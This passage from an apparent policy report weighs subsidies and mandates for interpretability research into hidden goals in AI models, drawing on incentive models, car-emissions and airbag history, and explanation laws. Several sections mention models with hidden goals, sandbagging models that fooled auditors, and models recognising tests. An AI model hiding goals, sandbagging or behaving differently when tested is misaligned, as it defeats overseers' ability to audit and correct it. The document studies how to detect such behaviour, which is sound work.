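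Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two ways to reduce the distortion. An employer can put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and offer strong incentives only in the first. For interpretability, a mandate might cover access for outside auditors and publication of detection rates, while other people receive long grants for open-ended research. An employer can also restrict competing activities when it cannot reward the desired one directly. A government that provides computing power for interpretability could bar recipients from using it to train more capable models.

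Mandates look better in models where measurement is easy. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, considers a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses. The supplier tends to invest too little in safety because the fees it negotiates capture only part of the benefit to its customers. Minimum safety standards, fines and well-chosen subsidies can all raise investment. The standards and fines reduce profits, and strict ones might delay adoption or drive the supplier out of the market, while the subsidies cost public money. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and considers only everyday failures such as toxic answers, not catastrophic risks. The model therefore helps show who pays for each policy, but it is of little use for judging policies on the search for hidden goals, where enforcement is the main difficulty.

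### A worked example

An invented example shows how mandates and subsidies can help or obstruct each other. A developer's only interpretability team has time for one project. Real research costs 10 and brings the developer a private benefit of 3, perhaps because its engineers can fix faults more quickly. Presentational work, such as attractive diagrams that nobody has checked against the model, costs 2 and brings no benefit.

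A mandate requires the developer to pass a test, and failing costs 20. Real research passes with probability 0.6, because the methods are immature and honest work is often inconclusive. Presentational work passes with probability p, which measures how easily the test is fooled. The expected net costs are:

- Real research: 10 − 3 + 20 × 0.4 = 15
- Presentational work: 2 + 20(1 − p)

Real research is the cheaper choice only if p is below 0.35. Without a mandate, doing nothing is free, so the developer will do real research only if a subsidy covers more than 70 per cent of its cost.

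| Policy | Chance that real research passes | Chance that presentational work passes (p) | Net cost of real research | Net cost of the cheapest alternative | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lever | No test | No test | 7 | 0 (doing nothing) | Nothing |
| 80% subsidy, no mandate | No test | No test | −1 | 0 (doing nothing) | Real research |
| Mandate with a good test | 0.6 | 0.3 | 15 | 16 | Real research |
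| Mandate with a poor test | 0.6 | 0.8 | 15 | 6 | Presentational work |
| Poor test and 80% subsidy | 0.6 | 0.8 | 7 | 6 | Presentational work |
| Poor test, 50% subsidy and better methods | 0.9 | 0.8 | 4 | 6 | Real research |

Without a mandate, an 80 per cent subsidy is enough to get the developer's team working on understanding the model. It is no longer enough once the government adds a mandate with a poor test, because the developer then gains more from having the team satisfy the regulator. This result assumes the team can do only one project. With the same subsidy, a developer with enough staff would do both.

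Larger fines do not solve the problem. Apart from the fine, real research costs the developer 5 more than presentational work. The developer therefore chooses real research only if the fine, multiplied by how much more likely real research is to pass the test, exceeds 5. When p is 0.8, real research is no more likely to pass. Doubling the fine to 40 would increase what the developer saves by choosing presentational work from 9 to 13.

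Public research can change this result by producing better methods or a better test. If better methods raise the probability that real research passes to 0.9, a subsidy of just over 30 per cent is enough, well below the 50 per cent in the table. If a better test lowers p from 0.8 to 0.3, the mandate works without any subsidy to the developer. Both kinds of research have large spillovers, since every developer can use the methods and every regulator can use the test.

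Honest work may not currently have the advantage in a test for hidden goals. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game, for example, capable auditors misjudged most of the models. A regulator that demanded a clear answer might therefore fail careful researchers who report that they are unsure, and pass a developer that confidently reports a clean result.

### When public money replaces private money

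Now suppose there is no mandate and real research is worth 12 to the developer instead of 3. The developer would pay for it without a subsidy. A 50 per cent subsidy would transfer 5 from taxpayers to the developer and might buy no additional research. Economists call it crowding out when public money replaces private spending that would have happened anyway.

Jaffe and colleagues point out that some subsidies for buying new equipment go to customers who would have bought it anyway. They expect more waste when a technology is already common than when it is new and expensive. By the same logic, a tax credit for all interpretability work would partly reward developers for debugging and for providing explanations to customers, which they already have commercial reasons to do. A grant for measuring how often audits miss hidden goals seems less likely to replace private spending, because the results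 would be useful to everyone and might embarrass the developer.

The number of trained scientists grows slowly, so a sudden increase in subsidies may also partly raise the pay of existing researchers without producing much more research. Jaffe and colleagues suggest supporting education and training alongside research. Even when a subsidy does increase interpretability work, society gains less if the additional researchers leave other useful safety research than if they leave work on making models more powerful.

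Mandates can be just as ineffective. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard below the level businesses have already chosen changes nothing. Similarly, a rule that requires some interpretability testing before release might not change what the most careful developers do, although it could still affect the less careful ones.

Public research can replace private research, but it may also encourage it. In the worked example, better public methods make the developer's own project worth doing with a smaller subsidy. Whether this effect is larger than crowding out is an empirical question, and the history of other technologies offers some evidence.

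### When a safety subsidy speeds up capabilities

The discussion so far has covered only a developer with no rivals. When developers are racing each other, a subsidy meant for safety may also help a developer build more powerful models, or lead it to build them sooner.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study subsidies for computing power. Developers in their model buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race, but a disaster hurts everyone. The level of safety is

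s = A · X_s^α · p^(−θ), where performance is p = B · X_p^β.

X_s and X_p are the amounts of computing used for safety and performance, and A and B describe how productive each use is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with computing. The key quantity is θ, which measures how much harder it gets to make a model safe as the model becomes more capable. A high θ means a large "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system compared with an unsafe one.

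When developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and that a developer doubles its computing for both purposes. If θ is 1.5, the safety level s, the odds that this developer avoids a disaster, falls by about 16 per cent. If θ is 0.5, it rises by about 19 per cent. A general computing subsidy could therefore raise or lower the risk of a disaster, depending on θ, even if every recipient spends part of it on safety.

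A small subsidy to one developer can make a disaster more likely by intensifying the race. A very large one makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. If only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising the more safety-conscious company, which expects safety to be difficult, is better when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. When their beliefs are closer, the same subsidy can do harm, partly because the rival may neglect safety to keep up.

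Jensen and colleagues checked these results by computer for many values but did not prove them. The result about very large subsidies also assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If developers value more powerful AI for its own sake, the favoured company may not relax once its rivals fall behind. Jensen and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Han and colleagues that compares taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. Both reduce risk under some conditions, but only taxes can lead to overregulation and lost innovation.

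A government could try to avoid the problem by paying only for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows why some of the benefit might still be lost. In the model, three companies choose how much computing to use for making models more capable, and safety research makes each later stage of development less dangerous. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive and the companies do not change their speed, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 63 per cent. But greater safety makes speed less dangerous, so the companies raise the share of computing used for capabilities from 50 to 61 per cent, and the risk falls only to 66 per cent. Across the improvements that Gan considers, the companies' faster pace cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain.

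A mandate can have a similar side effect. In Gan's model, requiring every company to devote 25 per cent of its computing to safety, up from 5 per cent, lowers the risk to 53.6 per cent, but the companies put all of the remaining 75 per cent into capabilities. If they also adopted a common research share that maximised their joint payoff, they would move much more slowly and the risk would fall to 4.1 per cent. Gan concludes that safety audits alone do not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

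These percentages depend on assumptions, so they are not forecasts. The starting risk of 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose other values so that the model would reproduce the assumed speed of the race. The direction of the effect is more useful than its size. In this model, subsidies and safety mandates both make the world safer, but by less than they would if companies didn't respond by speeding up.

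Safety research can also reveal information to competitors. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability once it has verifiable evidence. The warning helps people prepare, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory has made progress. In the model's mixed equilibrium, where the rival speeds up after only some warnings, paying for warnings produces more of them and makes each one more likely to accelerate the rival. The subsidy that minimises accident risk is positive but limited only if the laboratory itself has little to lose from an accident. This is a reason to be careful about rewarding the publication of interpretability findings about dangerous abilities. It is a much weaker objection to paying for research on auditing methods, which need not reveal how capable anyone's newest model is.

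*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when two companies would slow down without government intervention. Each chooses its speed while a safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate. In one pattern of behaviour, companies that are level with each other both pause if they are not too far above the threshold, but race if they are well above it. Faster safety research might therefore keep them close enough to the threshold to pause. The model does not test this, because the companies cannot affect the threshold and its rate of increase never changes.

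The research itself may help with capabilities too. An engineer who understands why a model fails at a task may be able to improve the model, regardless of who funded the research or why. A subsidy is most likely to speed up capabilities when it provides general computing power to competing developers or pays for findings that are directly useful in training. Paying outsiders to build better audits carries less of this risk, though Gan's result suggests that some risk remains.

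### What theory cannot settle

None of these models of AI competition separates interpretability from other safety work. They generally assume that spending more on safety, with capabilities held constant, makes AI safer. In Gan's baseline, one year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64 per cent. The interpretability experiments provide no comparable figure, and in AuditBench some tools made the investigating agent less successful. Theory can therefore suggest how to fund a useful method, but not whether interpretability will produce one or deserves funding more than other safety research.

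The choice of policy also depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, but regulators could estimate some of them before imposing penalties. To estimate p, they could commission genuine interpretability reports and deliberately uninformative ones, mix them, and see how often assessors pass each kind. If the uninformative reports passed as often as the genuine ones, public money would be better spent on improving the test than on enforcing it. Private benefits are harder to estimate, because developers know more than governments about what interpretability is worth to them, and a developer hoping for a subsidy has a reason to understate it.

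## How mandates and public research money worked in other technologies

American law forced carmakers to cut exhaust pollution with equipment that none of them yet sold, and American research grants have led private companies to patent more inventions. Mandates worked best where regulators could measure the result they wanted. This is a serious problem for a rule about hidden goals in AI models, because nobody has a test that can show a model has none.

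### The 1970 car standards

In 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require 90 per cent cuts in three pollutants from new cars. According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), it was not clear at the time how carmakers would achieve this, and the law let them use any technology. Its chief sponsor in the Senate, Edmund Muskie, said that industries would have to do what "seems to be impossible at the present time".

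Officials had earlier waited for technology to exist before requiring it. In the 1950s, a Los Angeles County supervisor wanted to require pollution controls on cars, but the county's lawyer advised that any such rule would be void until someone had perfected and marketed a satisfactory device. Slow progress in California and elsewhere led Congress to try a technology-forcing rule.

Carmakers fought the mandate. Lee Iacocca, then a senior executive at Ford, warned that it could "prevent continued production of automobiles". *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (Lee, Veloso and Hounshell, 2007) traces how the deadlines slipped.

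| Pollutant | Limit per mile | Original deadline | Deadline after delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams, later relaxed to 1.0 | 1976 | 1981 |

Five manufacturers, including General Motors and Ford, asked the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to suspend the 1975 standards, as the EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (1973) records. Its administrator, William Ruckelshaus, gave the industry one more year. But he also set interim standards so tough that carmakers were still angry, Time reported. By March 1975 his successor was considering suspending the standards for another year, according to a *Science* article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1975). Two years later, Congress postponed the full limits.

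Even the interim standards led carmakers to adopt the catalytic converter, which uses small amounts of platinum and similar metals to convert pollutants in exhaust into less harmful gases. The share of new cars with one rose from zero in the 1974 model year to about 81 per cent in 1975. The EPA later estimated that the full 90 per cent cut added about $746 to the cost of a car. By around 2001, new cars had equipment that could remove more than 95 per cent of all three pollutants.

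Carmakers at first preferred to adjust their existing engines. The adjusted engines of 1968 to 1974 ran less well and used more fuel, which encouraged people to tamper with the controls. Because the 1970 law required a result but not a particular method, companies could try several replacements. Honda and Chrysler introduced cleaner-burning engines, while Ford and General Motors developed different kinds of converter. If the law had required the method carmakers favoured in 1970, they might have kept working on engine adjustments. Similarly, a 2025 rule requiring sparse autoencoders would have committed AI developers to a disappointing tool.

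The law worked alongside other regulations. Lead in petrol made converters less effective, so regulators also had to require unleaded fuel, which carmakers could not supply. An article in Resilience argues that accounts of the converter often underrate the role of California, which had its own standards and pushed hard in the early 1970s.

### What patents add to the story

Patents are one way to check whether the rule caused invention or merely coincided with it. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2011) conclude in *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* that the rule led both carmakers and their suppliers to innovate. According to the paper's 2007 version, they identified 2,098 successful patent applications for emission controls between 1970 and 1998, and used official estimates of what the equipment cost to measure how strict the rules were.

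Higher costs were associated with more patents in 1970–73 and 1990–93, around the two toughest laws, and the association was stronger in the first period. The association was weakly negative in 1978–81, after Congress had postponed the full limits. American firms also became more inventive relative to foreign rivals, but only in the early years.

A companion paper makes these results look less secure. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, used almost the same patents but estimated a single average link for 1968–98, and found no significant link for emission controls. They argue that there were few new requirements in the 1980s, so an average would hide any effect in the decades on either side. That is plausible, but it means the finding depends on how researchers divide the years. The two papers also reach different conclusions about whether emission patents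 simply followed the general trend in car patents.

Neither paper has a comparison group of carmakers exempt from the rules, because foreign firms had to meet the same limits on cars they sold in the United States. The sudden appearance of catalytic converters in 1975 is probably better evidence that the law worked than anything in the regressions. The papers also cannot show whether the extra research on emissions displaced other research.

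### Sulphur dioxide and the form of the rule

Sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants allows a more direct comparison, because the US government both regulated it and paid for research on controlling it. The main control technology is the scrubber, which removes the gas from a plant's exhaust. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Control of SO2 emissions from power plants*, combined data on public research funding and patents with expert interviews, conference proceedings and estimates of how the technology improved with experience. They found that both regulation and the expectation of regulation stimulated invention. Public research funding and other "technology-push" policies appeared less effective at doing so.

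This favours mandates, though the comparison may be unfair to research funding. Public scientists may publish a discovery without ever patenting it, so patent counts can miss part of what the funding produced. Scrubbers also have almost no buyers unless a rule requires them, so research alone has little chance of being put to use. Much of the work on auditing models for hidden goals may also lack buyers without a rule.

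The form of the rule affected what firms invented. A 2003 study by the economist David Popp, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that the early rules, which required new plants to install scrubbers, led to research on making compliance cheaper but did little to make scrubbers remove more sulfur dioxide. A plant with an approved scrubber had no reason to pay for a better one.

In 1990, Congress created a market in permits to emit sulphur dioxide. Plants that removed more of the gas needed fewer permits, which gave them a financial reason to want better removal technology, and inventions after 1990 did improve removal. *Looking Back at Fifty Years of the Clean Air Act*, a review of studies of American air-quality rules, finds that permit trading has cut emissions more than conventional mandates have, and at lower cost.

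A law that required AI developers to run a particular interpretability test would resemble the early scrubber rules. Developers would look for cheaper ways to run the test, but they would gain nothing by making it catch more hidden goals. To reward better detection, a regulator would have to measure how well the tests detect hidden goals.

### Two studies of research grants

The best evidence on research money is stronger than the evidence on mandates because economists have found cases where who received funding was close to random.

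The US Department of Energy gives grants to small companies through the Small Business Innovation Research programme. Officials rank the applicants and fund those above a cut-off. Companies just above the cut-off should be much like those just below it, so later differences between them are probably due to the grant. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared these companies, using a method known as regression discontinuity. A later report for the Department of Energy (2019) describes the data, which cover applications and rankings from 1995 to 2013 in two programmes, one on fossil fuels and the other on energy efficiency and renewables.

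An early-stage grant, worth $150,000 in recent years, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. Howell's *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), an earlier version of the study, reports a rise from 10 per cent to 19 per cent. The grants also increased patenting and revenue, and they helped companies that were short of money the most.

In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, written for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Howell reports that the larger second-stage grants had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents weighted by how often others cited them. Almost 40 per cent of first-stage winners never applied for the second stage, and there were signs that those that did apply were the weaker companies.

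Howell's method compares companies near the cut-off for a grant, so it provides little evidence of how grants affect the strongest applicants. For interpretability, the results suggest that a small grant to a new auditing company would probably achieve more than the same sum given to a frontier developer, which can already pay for the work.

The second study concerns medical research. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) selects most of the projects it funds through peer review, and quirks in the review rules give some research areas more money than others for reasons unrelated to their promise. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) used these differences to estimate the effect of extra funding. They also developed a way to link particular grants to later private inventions, including ones outside the disease or field the grant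 was meant for.

An extra $10 million in NIH funding led to a net increase of 2.3 private-sector patents. NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a digest of an earlier version of the study, gives 3.1, so the estimate is not very stable. But both figures suggest that public money added to private invention rather than just replacing it. Howell likewise found that early-stage grants did not, on average, crowd out private capital.

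Neither study shows that mandates are unnecessary. Drug companies can sell what they patent, but only after testing it on patients to a regulator's satisfaction. Public research on interpretability is less certain to be put to use, and its results face no comparable trial, so a patented method for finding hidden goals might still miss most of them.

### The same carmakers and a slower mandate

Around the time of the emission standards, American regulators also tried to force carmakers to install airbags. Gerard and Lave (2007) compare the two rules in *Experiments in technology forcing*. The EPA succeeded with catalytic converters, while airbags took nearly 20 years to become compulsory. Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to politics and to how the agencies implemented the rules, rather than to the complexity or cost of the technologies.

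One such difference was the credibility of the deadlines. In an earlier paper, which Lee and colleagues summarise, Gerard and Lave point out that the EPA depended on Congress to delay its deadlines, whereas the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) could postpone its own. Carmakers therefore had more to gain from fighting NHTSA. The contrast is slightly overstated, since Ruckelshaus did grant a year's delay, but the long delays to the emission standards required an act of Congress.

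NHTSA also weakened its own rule by letting carmakers instead install a device that stopped a car from starting until the front-seat occupants fastened their belts. Ford chose that option. General Motors ordered 100,000 airbag sensors but sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then gave up. Chrysler made airbags standard in all its domestic cars in 1988, by which time buyers had become more willing to pay for safety.

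Lee and colleagues think Gerard and Lave pay too little attention to the technology, which required carmakers and suppliers to work closely together. They also found that airbag patents increased with the cost of complying with safety rules. If so, the mandate prompted invention long before it put airbags in most cars. A government that judged an interpretability policy by its patents or papers could think the policy had succeeded before the methods were widely used.

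### When a technology-forcing rule is likely to work

ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) lists 12 conditions that affect whether regulation stimulates innovation. It advises regulators to first study whether the conditions they cannot control are favourable, and then set long-term goals. The car cases suggest that four conditions are especially relevant to interpretability.

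| Condition | Car emissions in the 1970s | Airbags in the early 1970s | Hidden goals in AI models today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Grams per mile in a standard driving test | Forces on a crash-test dummy, with inconsistent results | No accepted test that a model has no hidden goal |
| Plausible technical path | Catalysts and cleaner engines | Working prototypes from several companies | Methods that find some planted goals |
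| Credible regulator | EPA, with limited power to delay | NHTSA, which could move its own deadlines | CAISSI (formerly CAISI), which relies on voluntary agreements |
| Firms able to use the knowledge | Carmakers and specialist suppliers | Carmakers and specialist suppliers | Developers, but few outsiders with access to frontier models |

The second condition rules out, for now, the most ambitious mandate, a duty to prove that a model has no hidden goal. The National Research Council defines a technology-forcing standard as one that companies can meet with technology already shown to work on an experimental or pilot scale. This duty doesn't fit that definition, because nobody has proved the absence of hidden goals even for a small model. A duty to detect a stated share of planted flaws would come closer, provided that methods that work in the laboratory could meet the target.

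Suppliers were important to the car standards because companies such as Corning, which made parts for catalytic converters, could profit from solving a problem that carmakers did not want to deal with. An independent auditing company might play the same role in AI, but it would need access to the models it inspects.

A credible regulator is the easiest of the four to create by law. Congress could give CAISSI legal powers and limit its freedom to postpone deadlines. But a regulator that cannot move a deadline can do a lot of harm if the target proves impossible. Such a limit therefore makes sense only once the technical path is reasonably clear.

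Grants depend less on these conditions. The Department of Energy could fund research without knowing which energy technology would succeed, and the NIH could do so without setting companies a deadline. But both agencies needed companies that could turn the research into something useful, and demand for products that detect hidden goals in AI models may have to come from a mandate.

### Why a tailpipe is easier to regulate

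California set up a standard driving test for measuring emissions in 1961, nine years before Congress demanded the 90 per cent cut. Because regulators already had a way to measure emissions, they could concentrate on forcing carmakers to develop the technology to reduce them.

The system has since become more thorough. By 2006, a manufacturer had to show before sale that each group of vehicles would still meet the limits at the end of its useful life, then set at 120,000 miles. Regulators and manufacturers also tested cars already in use to see whether the manufacturer's predictions had been right, and regulators could order a recall if a model failed.

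Interpretability has no measure equivalent to the grams of pollutant per mile used in car emissions standards. The closest measure is the detection rate for deliberately planted flaws, which may not predict how well hidden goals that arise in ordinary training can be detected.

Companies can cheat even when regulators have accurate measuring tools. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. Investigators could expose this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. AI models also sometimes recognise tests, though no one designed them to, and no comparable instrument would reveal a hidden goal once the test is over.

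### Whether a rule can create its own test

Supporters of a mandate reasonably reply that developers who had to prove something about their models would have a strong reason to invent ways of measuring it, and that waiting for a perfect test might mean waiting forever. A court considered this idea in a case about the airbag rule.

NHTSA's rule required cars to keep the forces on a crash-test dummy within set limits. Carmakers objected that airbags were not ready and that the dummy was unreliable. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit rejected the first objection. It held that the agency could require technology that did not yet exist, since otherwise carmakers would set the pace of safety improvements.

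But the judges accepted the second objection. The specifications allowed a dummy's neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on its head. Two dummies that met the specifications could therefore give different results for the same car. The engineering committee behind the specifications had described them as a guide, originally written for a research tool.

NHTSA promised to issue better dummy specifications later, and not to penalise a carmaker if differences between dummies explained a failed test. The court found both promises inadequate. It held that carmakers could not "simultaneously be required to develop a testing device" and the safety equipment it would measure. It struck out the dummy requirement and ordered NHTSA to delay the airbag deadline until a reasonable time after the agency had specified a better dummy.

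One judge, William Miller, dissented on this point. He thought the law allowed the agency to make industry help develop the test, and he feared that the majority had indefinitely postponed a promising safety device. The ruling also depended on a statute that required safety standards to be "stated in objective terms", so it would not bind Congress if Congress wrote a different kind of law for AI.

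Later events give each side some support. General Motors had already sent the agency suggestions for improving the dummy, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *49 C.F.R. Subpart E—Hybrid III Test Dummy* includes the company's drawings in the official specification of a later model. The prospect of a mandate therefore encouraged work on measurement, and a regulated company contributed to it. But the work has taken decades, and the Federal Register's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices* (2025) announces further changes to a dummy that represents a small woman and is used for the same safety standard.

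Emission controls are a more encouraging example. In 1981, some carmakers began installing onboard diagnostic systems, which monitor a car's emission controls, to help with servicing. California's regulators saw their value, expanded what the systems had to monitor, and made them compulsory on new cars. The mandate improved and spread a form of measurement that carmakers had invented for their own reasons.

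A model with a planted flaw resembles a crash-test dummy. Researchers can specify it precisely and give identical copies to different auditors, which would probably satisfy the court's demand for repeatable results. But the planted flaw may not resemble one that arises by accident, and the court did not decide whether the dummy was a good guide to human injuries. Engineers can at least compare dummies with people hurt in real crashes, while AI researchers have few, if any, confirmed cases of a hidden goal that arose by accident.

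The court's remedy could also serve as a model for an AI law. The government would pay for a test and publish it, and the deadline for developers would start only once the test was published. Developers would then gain from any delay in finishing the test, which is a good reason to have other people build it and to require developers to give those people access to their models in the meantime.

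## What laws that require explanations have produced

American lenders have had to give rejected applicants reasons for the decision since the 1970s, and the European Union and South Korea have since passed broader laws requiring explanations of automated decisions. These laws are the closest real test of an interpretability mandate. Many people have received reasons they can act on, and the laws have probably encouraged some research. But companies can often comply with after-the-fact explanations that may not reflect how the model actually reached its decision, and none of these laws requires a company to show that a model has no hidden goal.

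| Law | What the company must explain | To whom | How authorities check |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The main reasons for refusing credit | The applicant | Examinations of lenders, and lawsuits |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since 2018 | The logic behind a fully automated decision with serious effects | The person concerned | Complaints to data protection authorities, and lawsuits |
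| EU AI Act, Article 13 | How to interpret a high-risk system's output | The organisation using the system | Usually the maker's own assessment, then market inspectors |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements | The person affected | Mainly complaints |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, since January 2026 | The result, the main criteria behind it and an overview of the training data | Users, with a summary online | Ministry investigations, mostly on hold |

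### Reasons for refusing credit

A US lender that rejects an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered. AI researchers call this property faithfulness, and the law required it decades before the term was applied to AI.

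But the commentary requires very little detail. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant had lived somewhere too long or too briefly, and the commentary states that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. Lenders have mostly responded with short lists of standard reasons.

Even with a simple scoring system, a lender can honestly explain the same decision in more than one way. The commentary allows the lender to report the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind either people who barely passed or all applicants. In this invented example, the pass mark is 75.

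| | Income points | Debt points | Credit history points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | 20 | 15 | 25 | 60 |
| Average of those who barely passed | 24 | 25 | 27 | 76 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 22 | 30 | 87 |

Debt is the main reason under the first comparison, with a gap of 10 points, and income is the main reason under the second, with a gap of 15. The model is fully visible, and both answers are true because they answer different questions. A law meant to get one particular answer therefore has to specify the question.

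Machine learning makes the faithfulness requirement harder to meet, because a lender may not know which factors mattered. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender cannot use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse. The Bureau also warned that post-hoc explanation methods only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation.

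A lender that cannot explain its model's decisions can use a simpler model instead. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommended this for high-stakes decisions in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), arguing that simpler models are often about as accurate. Frontier developers don't have this option because nobody knows how to build a simple model that can do what a large language model does. A strict duty to explain might therefore improve lending models without improving anyone's understanding of frontier models.

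### Europe's right to an explanation

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, reviewed EU, US and UK policy documents from 2018 onwards and found that these often relied on coarse notions of explanation, partly because experts disagreed about what makes an explanation of an algorithm valid. The researchers worried that vague terms would let companies look responsible without changing much.

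Companies' early responses were uneven. For *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Dexe and colleagues recruited insurance customers in five European countries to ask 26 insurers how they set premiums. The replies had shortcomings and omissions, which the researchers attributed partly to the law's wording, including differences between its language versions.

The EU's Court of Justice settled part of the legal argument in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complicated formula would not meet that requirement, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might.

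This ruling helps people more than interpretability. It requires explanations to be faithful to the procedure the company actually used, but a company can find out how different data would change a result by rerunning the model with new inputs, without looking inside it. The court also held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. This gives an outsider a chance to compare the explanation with the model.

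The AI Act adds two duties, but neither has had much chance to work yet. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to supply instructions. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that made the decision. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 covers only decisions that use high-risk systems from the first group, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027.

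### South Korea's first year

South Korea's duty to explain applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas. The list in CSET's English translation of the law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, includes school assessments and public bodies' decisions about who qualifies for a service. Companies must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining such systems, but only as far as is technically feasible, according to Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. That limit makes the law realistic, but because companies can comply by explaining what existing tools allow, they have less incentive to invent better methods than they would under a technology-forcing rule.

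The penalties under South Korea's AI Framework Act are small. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025) describes fines of up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A company that explains its system badly would face a fine only if it also ignored an order to correct the problem. The science ministry can investigate suspected violations, including failures to explain high-impact systems to users, according to the Korean law firm Shin & Kim. But the US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes official documents in which the ministry says it wants an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

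Companies are still working out whether and how the law covers them. By late September, the government's help desk had received 461 online questions (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*). Of these, 212 were about transparency duties, such as labelling AI-generated content, and 117 were about whether a system counts as high-impact.

Whether the law covers an AI system used in lending can depend on how its terms are defined. At a seminar in November, the lawyer Kang Ji-won warned that a bank might build its own AI to screen loans and argue that the law does not apply because the bank provides customers with loans, not AI. Kang wanted lawmakers to rule out this reading, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. It is also unclear how to classify a system that only gives a score to an employee who makes the final decision.

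Developers of the most powerful models have a separate duty to identify, assess and reduce risks. In the 2025 draft decree, this duty covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations that also met criteria set by the ministry. The duty to explain applies to these developers only if their models are also used for something high-impact. South Korea's explanation duty therefore covers decisions about individuals rather than the models most likely to raise concerns about hidden goals.

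### How faithful the explanations are

Companies that need to explain a complicated model often use one of two post-hoc methods, LIME or SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to a person's data, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the credit for a score among the inputs, according to how much each one changes the score when added to different sets of the others. Most of the well-known tests of such methods date from before 2025 and used much smaller models than today's chatbots, and they found three kinds of problem.

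An explanation can barely change even when the model changes greatly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. They replaced the model's learned numbers with random ones, which should have completely changed any faithful explanation. Some methods passed, but others still produced much the same picture, mostly tracing the outlines of objects.

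Different methods can also give conflicting explanations of the same decision. Most of the 25 data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) had seen this happen. They had no principled way to choose, and some went with the method they liked best. A company that has to publish only one explanation could choose the most flattering one.

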